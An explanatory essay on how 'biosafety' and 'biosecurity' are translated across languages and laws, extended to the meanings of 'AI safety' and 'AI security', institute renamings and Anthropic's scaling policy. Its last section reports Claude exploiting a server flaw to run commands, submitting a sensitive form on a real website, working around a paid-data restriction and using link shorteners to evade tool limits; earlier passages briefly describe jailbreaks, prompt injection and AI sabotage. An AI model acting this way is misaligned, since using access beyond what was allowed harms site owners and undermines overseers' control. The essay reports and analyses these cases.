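| Chinese | 生物安全 (*shengwu anquan*) | 生物安全, 生物安保 (*shengwu anbao*) or 生物保障 (*shengwu baozhang*) | FAO prefers the word that also means biosafety |

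Danish has the neatest solution, which is to call biosecurity *biosikring*. *Sikkerhed*, like the German *Sicherheit*, is the state of being safe or secure, while *sikring* is the act of securing something, so *biosikring* suggests an action, such as locking a freezer. Estonian seems not to need a new word, because it already has different words for safety and security. EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, lists *bioohutus* for biosafety, and FAO lists *bioturvalisus* for biosecurity. Romanian is more likely to mislead English readers, because EU-OSHA translates "biosafety" as *biosecuritate*, the same word that FAO gives for "biosecurity".

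Several bodies coined Spanish terms for laboratory biosecurity at the same time. According to Rivas, WHO's Spanish laboratory manual used *bioseguridad* for biosafety and *bioprotección* for laboratory biosecurity. Spanish-speaking delegates to the Biological Weapons Convention suggested *biocustodia*, and by 2009 the UN's terminology database listed it provisionally beside *bioprotección*. *Custodia* means custody or safekeeping, so *biocustodia* clearly suggests guarding a collection.

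The Spanish government adopted the term *biocustodia*. In 2014 the foreign ministry published Pérez Mellado's *Recomendaciones para mejorar medidas de Biocustodia*, a guide to improving biocustody measures. Spain's national security department later described a "map" of the country's legal obligations in this area as a contribution to a National Biocustody Plan. But not all other Spanish speakers adopted the term. The DeCS entry for biosecurity, introduced in 2022 with a definition based on theft, misuse and intentional release, uses *bioaseguramiento* instead.

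The UN's lists also differ in how they translate "biosecurity". In Spanish, FAO gives *bioseguridad* and InforMEA gives *biocustodia*. In Russian, FAO gives биозащита and InforMEA gives биологическая безопасность. In Chinese, FAO gives 生物安全, with 生物安保 as an alternative, while InforMEA gives 生物保障 and uses 生物安全 for "biosafety".

Part of this conflict is reasonable. FAO's English definition concerns biological risks to food and agriculture, while InforMEA quotes a UN definition about protecting dangerous pathogens from theft, and different concepts may well need different translations. But translators often look up a word rather than a concept, and will find whichever concept the list contains. Of the definitions that UNEP lists under "biosecurity", *biocustodia* suits only the one about theft from laboratories. A Spanish farmer told to improve *biocustodia* might be confused, because the word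 implies guarding something.

FAO's entry defines the term differently in different languages. The English, Spanish, Russian and Chinese definitions are about managing risks in food and agriculture, but the Turkish one describes measures to prevent unauthorised access to valuable biological materials and their theft or misuse. Someone using the thesaurus to translate a Turkish text about laboratory security into one of those other languages would find a word that seemed to match perfectly, but readers might think the text was about farms.

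Lists of terms can also spread errors. A glossary on ProZ, a website for translators, pairs *bioprotección* with FAO's definition of biosecurity in food and farming. The entry links to Rivas's article, but Rivas uses *bioseguridad* for FAO's sense and *bioprotección* for WHO's.

### China's law

China's 生物安全法 took effect in April 2021. English writers usually call it the Biosecurity Law, but some call it the Biosafety Law. Both translations are possible because 安全 (*anquan*), like the German *Sicherheit*, can mean either safety or security. A translator who knew 生物安全 from the Chinese title of the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, or from China's regulations on laboratories that handle pathogens, would naturally write "biosafety".

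The law's contents favour "biosecurity" as the translation. Article 3 makes 生物安全 an important part of national security. Article 2 applies the law to biotechnology, laboratories, invasive species, drug-resistant microbes, bioterrorism, biological weapons, and outbreaks of disease in people, animals and plants. This scope is close to an umbrella definition, and would cover the bird flu outbreak, the stolen anthrax, the infected technician, the pandemic and the engineered attack.

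The Chinese law also covers more than most umbrella definitions, because it regulates human genetic resources. If a foreign company wanted to take Chinese patients' blood samples out of the country to study their genes, the law would treat this as a matter of 生物安全, even if the samples could not infect anyone. English readers would have little reason to expect such a rule from the word "biosecurity".

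No single English word fits 生物安全 throughout China's Biosecurity Law. One chapter covers the 生物安全 of laboratories that handle pathogens, and English-speaking laboratory staff would call much of this biosafety. Translating the term as "biosecurity" every time keeps it consistent, as it is in Chinese, but may lead those staff to expect a chapter on theft. Using "biosafety" for that chapter would suit them better, but it would suggest that Chinese legislators had drawn a distinction that 生物安全 does not express. "Biosecurity Law" is the better title if the translator adds a note on the law's scope.

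### One European law in three languages

The European Union's Animal Health Law allows a closer comparison, because all its language versions have equal legal force. Where the English version defines "biosecurity", the German version defines *Schutz vor biologischen Gefahren* ("protection against biological hazards") rather than *Biosicherheit*, and the Spanish version defines *bioprotección*.

The Spanish choice was a change from the EU's animal health strategy for 2007 to 2013, which Rivas reports had used *bioseguridad* for measures of this kind. Other animal health bodies kept the older word. In WOAH (2023), a report from the World Organisation for Animal Health, experts discuss a revised definition of *bioseguridad* that would include people's behaviour. A Spanish vet therefore has to know that *bioseguridad* in WOAH's documents and *bioprotección* in EU law mean nearly the same thing,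 although a laboratory manager would use them for different things.

German vets seem to prefer *Biosicherheit* to the longer official phrase. Their national chamber, the Bundestierärztekammer (2026), explained members' duties under the law in an article on *Biosicherheit* and used the official phrase for the legal text.

Article 16, on laboratories, shows how much can depend on these choices.

| Provision | English | Spanish | German |
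|---|---|---|---|
| What laboratories must do | Biosecurity, biosafety and bio-containment | *bioprotección, bioseguridad y biocontención* | Protection against biological hazards, and biological containment |
| What the Commission may regulate further | The same three | The same three | Protection against biological hazards, biological safety and biological containment |

The English and Spanish texts name three kinds of measure both where they set out what laboratories must do and where they list the subjects on which the Commission may make more detailed rules. The German text leaves biosafety out of the first passage but includes it, as *biologische Sicherheit*, in the second, a few lines later. Perhaps the translator thought that "protection against biological hazards" already included biosafety, which in ordinary German it does. The omission probably has little practical effect, because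 every version requires laboratories to stop disease agents from escaping. But a German lawyer might wonder why the legislators listed biological safety separately in only one of the paragraphs.

The proposed Biotech Act makes consistency harder, because its English text uses "biosecurity" for safeguards against misuse. Translators of EU law try to reuse the terms of earlier laws. If they reused *Schutz vor biologischen Gefahren* in the new act, German readers who knew the older law might expect rules about animal disease. *Bioprotección* would suit Spanish laboratory staff, since WHO already uses it for protection against theft and misuse. But the word would then mean one thing in EU law on farms and another in EU law on biotechnology, as "biosecurity" would in English.

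### Does context settle the meaning?

Rivas points out that context usually makes clear what these words mean, which is surely true. A German vet who reads about *Biosicherheit* in an article on disinfecting boots will not think of terrorists, and people in every language cope with words that have several meanings. Andersson and colleagues document no actual harm, which is consistent with this, although they were not looking for it.

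Context helps least in short texts, such as titles, budget lines and job advertisements, and in texts that several professions read. If the ministry in the earlier example told its veterinary research station in German to strengthen *Biosicherheit*, the staff could still disagree over fencing, locks and air filters, because the station has both cattle and a freezer full of virus. The case for air filters would be stronger than in English, since preventing leaks is a standard meaning of the German word.

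Rivas does not think context is enough either. He advises translators to find out which organisation's usage a text follows, which he calls checking a term's "traceability". The EU's terminology database helps because it has separate entries for laboratory biosafety, laboratory biosecurity and livestock biosecurity. According to the livestock entry, the *Oxford English Dictionary*'s earliest example of "biosecurity" dates from 1985 and has the farming sense, which supports the view that the word was not first used about weapons.

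### Borrow, coin or describe

When context is not enough, a writer can borrow the English word, as the Ethics Council did. This avoids having to negotiate a new term and helps readers find the international literature. It suits specialists, who often know the English terms already. But Andersson and colleagues warn that borrowed words lose the associations that help native speakers understand them. A German who has never seen the word "Biosecurity" cannot work out how it differs from "Biosafety". Borrowing also keeps the English ambiguity, because "Biosecurity" could still refer to protecting a poultry farm from disease. FAO left the word in English in some translations, a choice Rivas calls unsatisfactory.

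A coined word is better for titles and for the names of laws and institutions, where a writer cannot stop to explain. *Biosikring* and *biocustodia* are short, and their ordinary roots hint at their meaning. But it is hard to get everyone to use the same word for the same thing. *Bioprotección* had a clear meaning in WHO's manual, but the EU then used it for biosecurity on farms. Agreement may be easier in a language with one central authority, or with few speakers in few countries, than it has been in Spanish.

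The remaining choice is to describe the measure. Groneick (2015), an official in the German foreign ministry, does this in an article on a German programme that helps other countries to prevent the misuse of pathogens. The programme had a budget of about €23 million for 2013 to 2016, so it mattered which measures *Biosicherheit* covered. Groneick separates "the safe handling of pathogens" from "securing pathogens against deliberate access by unauthorised people", and puts the English terms in brackets after the German descriptions. A translator could translate either phrase into English and back with little loss of meaning.

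A description is useful only if it is specific. *Schutz vor biologischen Gefahren* is longer than *Biosicherheit* but hardly narrower, since a stolen anthrax culture is also a biological hazard. Only the definition in the Animal Health Law limits the phrase to animal disease, and readers who see the phrase elsewhere will not have that definition. Groneick's wording is more useful because it names both what to protect and whom to protect it from.

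In most documents, a writer could describe the measure once and then use a short word for it. The inspector from the first example would need to write one longer sentence. In German, the report could state that the laboratory handles its pathogens safely but does not protect them well enough from thieves, and no translator would need to know the word "biosecurity".

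## French biosécurité and biosûreté: two words that cross over

Unlike their German counterparts, French laboratory specialists have separate words for biosafety and biosecurity, but the two are easy to mix up. *Biosécurité* means biosafety, although it looks like "biosecurity", and the word for laboratory biosecurity is *biosûreté*.

Nils Braun, who analyses biological and chemical threats at the French prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security, distinguishes the two words in a review in *Revue des enjeux de sûreté, de sécurité et de dualité* (Braun, 2025). *Biosécurité* covers measures against accidental leaks and infections in a laboratory. *Biosûreté* covers measures against malicious acts, such as stealing a strain for an attack or acquiring a key skill to misuse it. The 2007 escape of foot-and-mouth virus from Pirbright comes under *biosécurité*, and the American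 anthrax letters come under *biosûreté*.

French regulations make the same division with the longer phrases *sécurité biologique* and *sûreté biologique*. The *Arrêté du 23 janvier 2013 relatif aux règles de bonnes pratiques* (2013), an order issued by five ministries, covers laboratories that handle microbes and toxins on an official list. For *sécurité biologique*, a laboratory has to consider how dangerous the microbe is, how much of it staff handle, whether the work could release it as an aerosol, and how far it could spread after an accident. These factors help determine the level of containment and the protective equipment. For *sûreté biologique*, the laboratory has to look for weaknesses that could lead to loss, theft, diversion or deliberate release. It considers likely threats and targets, the building's location, the computer system and the periods when the site is closed.

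The distinction depends on the word *biologique*. The order's glossary defines *sécurité* on its own as the absence of any risk of unacceptable harm, which would cover both a burglary and a leak. It has no entry for *sûreté*.

Canada publishes its rules in both languages and uses the same pair. In French, its *Canadian Biosafety Handbook* is titled *Guide canadien sur la biosécurité* (Public Health Agency of Canada, 2016). One chapter explains how to manage a *programme de biosécurité*, and the next, on *biosûreté*, covers security plans and staff clearances. But *sécurité* means security in *habilitations de sécurité*, the French term for those clearances, and safety in *enceintes de sécurité biologique*, the ventilated cabinets that protect staff from infection.

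The origins of the words don't help a reader guess which French term means "biosafety" and which means "biosecurity". *Sûreté*, *sécurité* and the English "security" all come from the Latin *securitas*, while "safety" has a different root. English also has "surety", a close relative of *sûreté*, but the US military uses "biological surety" to cover both safety and security.

### Where the rule breaks down

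A translator who simply swapped the words would often be wrong, because *biosécurité* has several other meanings. Valleron says that French usage puts both English fields under *biosécurité*, and follows that usage. His article covers accidents, bioterrorism and biological weapons, but not natural epidemics, and does not use the word *biosûreté*. For protection against attack specifically, he uses the English "biosecurity". Yet the section headed *La biosécurité* is about laboratory practice and accidents, so the word has a narrower meaning there than in the rest of the article. Valleron and Braun published in the same journal, a year apart.

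The name of France's official advisory council on misuse, the Conseil national consultatif pour la biosécurité (CNCB), also departs from the laboratory rule. The council has equal numbers of scientists and government representatives. According to Braun, it concentrates on dual-use research, which he treats as a third kind of risk, separate from laboratory accidents and theft, because the danger comes from publishing the results. Valleron says the council defines *biosécurité* as concerning the risks from biological and chemical weapons. The correct translation of its name is therefore "National Advisory Council for Biosecurity", even though the laboratory rule would give "Biosafety".

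In farming, *biosécurité* means what "biosecurity" means in English. Valleron notes that the general public uses the word for things like the risk that pathogens will infect farm animals or wildlife. The French text of the EU's Animal Health Law also uses *biosécurité* for its measures against animal disease.

In French, therefore, the laboratory's failure at Pirbright and the precautions on nearby farms are both matters of *biosécurité*. If the ministry told its veterinary research station to strengthen *biosécurité* rather than "biosecurity", the herd manager would still order fencing and the engineer would have good reason to improve the air filters, but the head of the laboratory might leave the locks alone. If the ministry asked for *biosûreté* instead, the locks would be the obvious place to start.

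Reference lists disagree about what *biosécurité* means. EU-OSHA's thesaurus uses it to translate "biosafety", with a definition about containing pathogens. InforMEA uses it to translate "biosecurity", with the UN definition about protection from theft. Two translators who each consulted only one of these lists could choose opposite meanings, both with official support.

The French title of WHO's laboratory biosafety manual, *Manuel de sécurité biologique en laboratoire*, uses *sécurité biologique* instead of *biosécurité*. The longer phrase is clearer to readers who know it from French regulations, but it still contains *sécurité*, which an English speaker may take for "security".

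In Canada the exceptions are milder. In March 2026 the public health agency published *Gestion des risques associés à la possibilité de double usage* (2026), a guideline on dual-use research. It belongs to a series called *Ligne directrice canadienne sur la biosécurité*, although the series covers *biosûreté* too. The series title uses one field's name as a general heading, much as the English "Biosafety Handbook" has a chapter on biosecurity. The guideline's list of abbreviations is more confusing for a beginner because *agent* and *sécurité* each have two meanings in it. An *agent de la sécurité biologique* is a biological safety officer, while an *agent biologique à cote de sécurité élevée* is a microbe or toxin that needs special security.

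### A mistranslation at FAO

Delegates at FAO's meeting in Bangkok anticipated the problem. The French version of their report, *Consultation technique sur la gestion du risque biologique* (2003), records "a long debate" about terminology. The delegates finally recommended using the English word in every language version, in italics and with a capital letter.

The French text does not do this consistently. A paragraph about a website for sharing official information uses *biosécurité* instead. Other paragraphs use *sécurité biologique* for the safe handling of modified organisms under the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety. The report then calls the protocol's Biosafety Clearing-House a centre for exchanging data on "Biosecurity", but keeps the English initials, BCH, in which the B stands for "Biosafety".

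So an official translation did replace one field's name with the other's. The error probably did little harm, since FAO counts modified organisms as part of biosecurity anyway and the initials would help a reader find the right website. It is still notable because the delegates who produced the document had discussed the word at length. The treaty's French title avoids both words by calling the subject *la prévention des risques biotechnologiques*, the prevention of biotechnological risks.

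### In a nuclear plant, sûreté means safety

In an older and better-known French use, *sûreté* means safety, not security as in *biosûreté*. The *Loi n°2006-686 du 13 juin 2006 relative à la transparence* (2006), a law on nuclear transparency and security, makes *sûreté nucléaire* (nuclear safety) one part of *sécurité nucléaire*, along with radiation protection, action against malicious acts, and civil protection after an accident. Vie publique's *Sûreté nucléaire*, a page from a French government information service, quotes a definition of the term as the technical and organisational measures, from a plant's design to its dismantling, that aim to prevent accidents or limit their effects.

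The *Loi n° 2024-450 du 21/05/24 relative à l'organisation de la gouvernance* (2024) expanded the definition, now in France's environment code, to include the general aim of protecting human health and the environment. The same law gave the regulator its present form, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection. A biologist used to *biosûreté* might suppose from the name that the regulator's main job was to prevent the theft of uranium.

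| Field | Against accidents | Against theft and attack | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| French laboratories | *biosécurité* or *sécurité biologique* | *biosûreté* or *sûreté biologique* | *biosécurité*, as Valleron uses it |
| French nuclear law | *sûreté nucléaire* | No single noun; the law refers to action against malicious acts | *sécurité nucléaire*, with radiation protection and civil protection |

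The two fields don't mirror each other exactly, because *sécurité nucléaire* in French law includes safety as well as protection against attack. In the International Atomic Energy Agency's French publications, it has the narrower meaning of the English term "nuclear security". Valleron's *biosécurité* is closer to the French legal usage because it covers both accidents and malice.

In a French nuclear power station, *sûreté* means preventing equipment failures and coping with them, but in a laboratory it means preventing theft and unauthorised access. Suppose an engineer leaves a nuclear power station to work in a high-containment laboratory, and the director asks for a report on the building's *sûreté*. The engineer might spend a month on the ventilation and the standby generator when the director wanted to know about key cards and missing vials. A laboratory security officer who moved to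 the power station could make the opposite mistake and write about intruders when the operator wanted to know about the cooling system.

Both people would be using ordinary professional French, so neither would have a reason to look the word up. This makes the error harder to catch than a foreigner's, because a foreigner expects trouble with the vocabulary.

Even a careful specialist can use both patterns in one article. Braun writes that the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima led experts to revise standards of *sûreté*, using the word in its nuclear sense. In the section on laboratory accidents, Braun writes that these also led to rules of *sûreté*, such as no longer sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth. By Braun's own definitions, those rules belong to *biosécurité*. Braun ends the next section, on malice, by writing that *sûreté* in biology has gradually caught up with the nuclear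 field. Because this follows several pages on theft and terrorism, *sûreté* here presumably means protection against attack, but a nuclear engineer who read only that sentence would think of accidents.

### One rule, translated twice

A Canadian laboratory might have the rule "The laboratory must review its biosecurity plan every year." A translator who chooses the French word that looks most similar will write *plan de biosécurité*, while one who considers the plan's purpose will write *plan de biosûreté*, the term in the Canadian handbook. In the table, a second translator who knows French laboratory usage translates each version back into English. The last row uses the French order of 2013 to show what the staff would have to examine.

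| Step | Translating by resemblance | Translating by function |
|---|---|---|
| French version | *Le laboratoire doit réexaminer chaque année son plan de biosécurité.* | *Le laboratoire doit réexaminer chaque année son plan de biosûreté.* |
| Back into English | The laboratory must review its biosafety plan every year. | The laboratory must review its biosecurity plan every year. |
| What staff examine | Containment, protective equipment, aerosols and the spread of contamination | Possible thieves and targets, stocks, computer systems and periods when the site is closed |

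Staff who received the first version could follow it fully by replacing a worn filter, ordering better masks and filing the review on time, without anyone asking who had a key to the freezer.

Translating the text back into English, a common way to check a translation, exposes the mistake only if the second translator knows the laboratory usage. A second translator who also goes by resemblance will turn *biosécurité* back into "biosecurity". The result will match the original English sentence word for word and satisfy the person checking it, even though the French version is wrong and has led staff to review their air filters.

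A translator who knows that nuclear safety is *sûreté nucléaire* may make the opposite, understandable error of translating biosafety as *biosûreté*. French laboratory staff would then read "Report every biosafety incident" as an instruction to report thefts and break-ins, and a technician who pricked a finger with a contaminated needle might not report the accident.

### Does French have one word or two?

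French today has separate words for "biosafety" and "biosecurity", so it would be wrong to describe it now as Zmorzynska and Hunger did in 2008, as one of four languages in which both terms translate into the same word. Braun, the French ministries and the Canadian public health agency all distinguish the two fields, and *biosûreté* is an ordinary term in their documents.

The claim may have been more accurate when Zmorzynska and Hunger made it. The order of 2013 links the requirement for both *sécurité* and *sûreté biologiques* to a French decree of June 2010, eighteen months after they wrote. Braun also reports that a 2008 book on biological threats by three scientists, Patrice Binder, Patrick Berche and Henri Korn, prompted the government to create the CNCB. The book's subtitle was *Biosécurité et responsabilité des scientifiques*, so some of the people most concerned about misuse were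 using *biosécurité* for it that same year.

Zmorzynska and Hunger were also right that a single French word can translate both "biosafety" and "biosecurity". *Biosécurité* still has both meanings in Valleron's article and in the EU and UN term lists taken together. Unlike German, French has a second word that specialists have agreed on, *biosûreté*, but many writers don't use it.

*Biosûreté* is the more dependable word. In Braun's review and the Canadian documents, it refers to protection against theft and malice, so a translator can usually write "biosecurity". If *biosécurité* appears beside it as a separate subject, *biosécurité* almost certainly means biosafety. If *biosécurité* appears alone, the translator has to find out whether the author is writing about a laboratory, a farm or a weapon. An author can prevent this confusion by writing *protection contre le vol* (protection against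 theft) or *prévention des fuites accidentelles* (prevention of accidental leaks), which mean the same thing in a laboratory as in a nuclear plant.

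## What "AI safety" and "AI security" each cover in English

"AI safety" and "AI security" each have several meanings, even though English has separate words for safety and security. German has a different problem, because *Biosicherheit* can mean either biosafety or biosecurity. If a ministry told an AI company to "strengthen security", one manager might put better locks on the servers, while another might stop the company's chatbot from answering questions about nerve gas.

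### Meanings of "AI safety"

In its narrowest use, "AI safety" means preventing misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims, or acts in ways, that its developers did not intend. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, published a pilot report on one form of misalignment it called sabotage, in which a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report leaves out threats in which people intentionally causing harm are central, as well as milder misalignment, such as a model's tendency to flatter its users.

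"AI safety" can also mean preventing harmful outputs. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, count false information, toxic or discriminatory replies and harmful instructions as chatbot safety problems. A chatbot that gives wrong medical advice because its training data was poor has a safety problem in this sense, even if it has no hidden aims.

A car engineer who hears "AI safety" would probably think first of product safety, meaning that a machine containing AI works reliably. Lin and colleagues give the examples of a self-driving car that must perceive the road in a sudden downpour and a medical system that misreads an X-ray because of a flaw in the image.

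Some writers use "AI safety" for all these things and for deliberate misuse too. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, includes in the term preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes". Lin and colleagues trace this breadth to the mid-2000s, when the field mainly aimed to keep hypothetical superintelligent systems beneficial to humanity. A well-known 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, concentrated on accidents and treated security as a separate but closely related field. As the list of known risks grew, some people kept using "AI safety" for all of them.

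### Meanings of "AI security"

For a company's security staff, "AI security" often means protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, repeatedly calls for precautions against weight theft. Someone who copies the weights has the model, even though the originals stay in place, much as a thief can take a trace of a culture and leave the vial in the freezer.

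Computer scientists often use "AI security" more broadly, to mean protecting AI systems from attack. Even without a copy of a model's weights, an attacker might corrupt the data that the model learns from, or use prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into the text that the model reads.

A third meaning is preventing people from using AI for weapons or crime. Peter Kyle (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, gave chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of AI risks "with security implications". In these cases the AI system may be working perfectly while someone uses it to harm others.

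"Security" can also mean national security in general. When the UK government adopted the word for its AI institute, it made safeguarding national security a founding principle of its approach to AI. American officials are similarly concerned about "malign foreign influence" through other countries' AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). A foreign chatbot that spreads propaganda could count as a national security problem even if nobody had stolen, attacked or misused it.

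The three questions that sorted the senses of "biosecurity" also separate most of these.

| Sense | What the measures protect | Source of harm | Direction of the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: misalignment | Anyone the system could harm | Behaviour that the developers did not intend | The system stays within limits |
| Safety: harmful outputs | Users and the people around them | Mostly accident | Harmful text and images stay in |
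| Safety: products | Users and bystanders | Accident, including bad weather | Often no barrier, only better design |
| Security: weights | Whoever a stolen model could harm, and the owner | Intent | People stay away from the weights |
| Security: attacks | The AI system, its data and its users | Intent | Attackers stay out |
| Security: misuse | Victims of weapons and crime | Intent | People stay away from dangerous abilities |
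| Security: national | A country and its people | Mostly intent | Depends on the threat |

Misalignment is the hardest to classify by source of harm. It is an accident in that no person wanted it, but a misaligned system, unlike a leaking flask, may take a series of well-chosen steps towards a goal. Misalignment is easier to classify by the question about barriers, since the aim is to keep the system within limits, as a biosafety officer keeps a virus inside a cabinet.

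### Two institutes change their names

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Kyle wrote that the new name "better reflects the Institute's focus", which implies that the institute had this focus before the name changed. This is largely fair, because in 2024 the institute was already testing what models could do in chemistry, biology and hacking.

Some of the institute's work did change. The government added a criminal misuse team, in partnership with the Home Office, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, cited a partnership with the government's defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military and national security uses of AI.

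Misalignment remained part of the institute's work, although the new name might not suggest it. Ten days after the announcement, in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), a minister warned that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and called the institute critical to dealing with them. The institute also kept its abbreviation, AISI, which can stand for both names.

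On 3 June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that its AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name without adding "security". The new body stayed within the government's standards agency, NIST (2025), and would help industry test and secure commercial AI systems. Broadband Breakfast quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that it would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". As elsewhere in AI policy, "biosecurity" here presumably means protection against misuse.

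CAISI's tasks therefore sound more like security work than its name does. Yet Lutnick complained, in remarks quoted by CIO Dive, that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reports that the centre would focus more on AI's commercial potential while still evaluating AI systems' safety and vulnerabilities.

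Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an article for an advocacy group, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition. Both could be right, because an agency can run the same tests for a different purpose. The word "demonstrable" may matter more than the name, because it favours risks that officials can already show. In June 2025, hacking was easier to show than a model secretly pursuing its own aims.

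### Where the proposed definitions disagree

Lin and colleagues want to divide the two fields by intent. They define AI safety as a system's ability "to avoid causing unintended harmful outcomes", and AI security as its ability to withstand "intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations".

They justify the division with an example from computer networks. Alice sends Bob a message, and noise on the line may garble it. Alice can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation, and if the numbers differ, he knows that something went wrong. If Eve alters the message on purpose, she can calculate a new checksum to match, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key to detect the change. The damage to the message could be identical in both cases, but defending against an intelligent opponent requires a different tool. Footbaths on farms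 are similarly limited, because they help prevent the accidental spread of disease but don't stop someone from spreading it on purpose.

Misuse is harder for Lin and colleagues to place. Suppose a customer asks a model with no restrictions to help make a weapon, and it does. The definition of security does not clearly apply, because the customer has not attacked the model's data, algorithms or operations. Nor does the definition of safety, because the customer intended the harm. Lin and colleagues assign deliberate misuse to security, but when they list the problems of chatbots, they put "inherently harmful instructions" under safety and deliberately requested malicious code under security. A chatbot's refusal to write a computer virus could count as either safety or security, and screening DNA orders is hard to classify in the same way.

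Qi, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, had defined the terms differently. For them, safety is about the undesirable consequences when AI fails, while security is about protecting particular parts, properties or functions of a system. They suggest that this distinction helps explain a dispute about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. If a user tricks a chatbot into explaining how to pick a lock, using information available in any public library, someone who judges by consequences would see little harm, but someone responsible for the restriction would see that it had failed and that the next user might ask for something worse.

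Lin and colleagues sometimes also use "safety" to describe the outcome, as Qi and colleagues do. They say that when an attacker takes over a self-driving car and crashes it, a security breach has caused a safety failure. This is inconsistent with their own definition, which limits safety to unintended harm, because the attacker meant to crash the car.

Safety and security can conflict under any of these definitions, as they do over labels on smallpox vials. Lin and colleagues note that making a model's workings easier to inspect helps developers find faults but may also show attackers its weaknesses. Training a model to resist attacks can make it less accurate or less fair on ordinary requests.

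### The EU code puts both words in one title

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses both words in the title of one of its three chapters, the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), published in July 2025. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter applies to providers of the most powerful models and not to AI systems built with them, so other rules mostly cover product safety in the car engineer's sense.

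SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* gives examples of the risks that the AI Act requires these companies to manage, including easier development of chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over a model. In the code, "safety" measures reduce such risks whether they come from users or from the model. "Security" is narrower. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says companies must protect their models and physical infrastructure well enough to prevent unauthorised release, access or theft, and must also consider threats from insiders.

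A chatbot's refusal to help with a chemical weapon is therefore a safety measure under the European code, although chemical weapons were the first reason Kyle gave for replacing "safety" with "security" in Britain. A British official and a European one could agree on what a company should do but use different words for it. Because the code covers safety and security in one chapter, a company that signs it has to address the risk of chemical weapons whichever word the company uses.

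### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic once classified the precautions in its policy by "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), named after laboratory biosafety levels. Biosafety levels are about accidents, so a reader who knew this might expect AI Safety Levels to be about containing a model that misbehaves.

The best-known level, ASL-3, is mostly about people who want to misuse or steal the model. Anthropic's (2026) page on the policy's history describes its 2024 plans for ASL-3 under two headings. "Deployment safeguards" were meant to stop customers from misusing a model, especially for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Software would check requests and replies in real time, and a slower check would look for anything the first had missed. Partners who needed looser restrictions would have to show that they were trustworthy and their work was beneficial. This requirement resembles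 the test of "legitimate need and peaceful purposes" that the EU wants DNA suppliers to apply.

"Security safeguards" were mainly meant to protect the model weights. The company planned to require more than one person to approve access to them, use fake weights as bait for intruders, and search its premises for listening devices. A laboratory manager would call nearly all of these measures biosecurity.

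The company has since reduced the role of the levels. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first policy, in 2023, committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put the required precautions in place in time. A rewrite in February 2026 separated what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The current version, in force since July 2026, still uses ASLs to describe existing precautions. For future models, Anthropic found lists of specific controls too rigid and now prefers to say what a developer should be able to argue about the risk, and which kinds of people the argument must cover.

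The policy's recommendations for the industry are organised around four thresholds, which are abilities or uses of AI that call for stronger precautions.

| Threshold | What developers should guard against | Nearest laboratory term |
|---|---|---|
| AI can help people with basic training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Misuse by customers; opportunistic theft of weights | Biosecurity |
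| AI can replace the rare experts needed for new types | Misuse and theft by well-funded groups | Biosecurity |
| People rely heavily on AI with access to sensitive assets | Sabotage by the AI system | Biosafety, loosely |
| AI can automate or greatly speed up research, including research on AI | Misuse and theft, even by leading states; malicious staff; AI with dangerous goals | Both |

So theft and misuse are the whole concern at two of the thresholds and part of it at a third. The policy also uses a second numbered scale, borrowed from the research organisation RAND, for protection against thieves. The "SL" in that scale's "SL4" stands for "security level", while the "S" in "ASL-3" stands for "safety", although ASL-3 includes security against theft. The two abbreviations could easily confuse a newcomer.

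The policy also differs from laboratory practice on insiders. After the anthrax letters, laboratories paid much more attention to their own staff. In May 2025, by contrast, Anthropic did not require ASL-3 security to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that only a few employees could steal a model, and that large numbers of people were more likely to gain access to an unrestricted one through a jailbreak. At the fourth threshold, however, Anthropic recommends controls on everyone up to the chief executive. It also plans to watch for worrying behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". In Anthropic's terms, then, an AI system can be an insider as well as something to guard, unlike a virus in a freezer.

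### A model that gets around restrictions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web-fetching tool. US government agencies ran some of the websites involved. Anthropic briefed the White House and the agencies, and judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

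These actions were accidents in the sense that Anthropic had not intended them. But intruders also exploit flaws to run commands, and a server's owner might reasonably object whether a person or an AI did it.

Under Lin and colleagues' definitions, this is a safety problem, because none of their example adversaries (hackers, criminal organisations, people working for states and malicious insiders) was behind Claude's actions. Under Qi and colleagues' distinction, it is both a safety and a security problem. The safety failures were minor because the consequences were small, but several restrictions did not hold, which is a security failure regardless of the damage.

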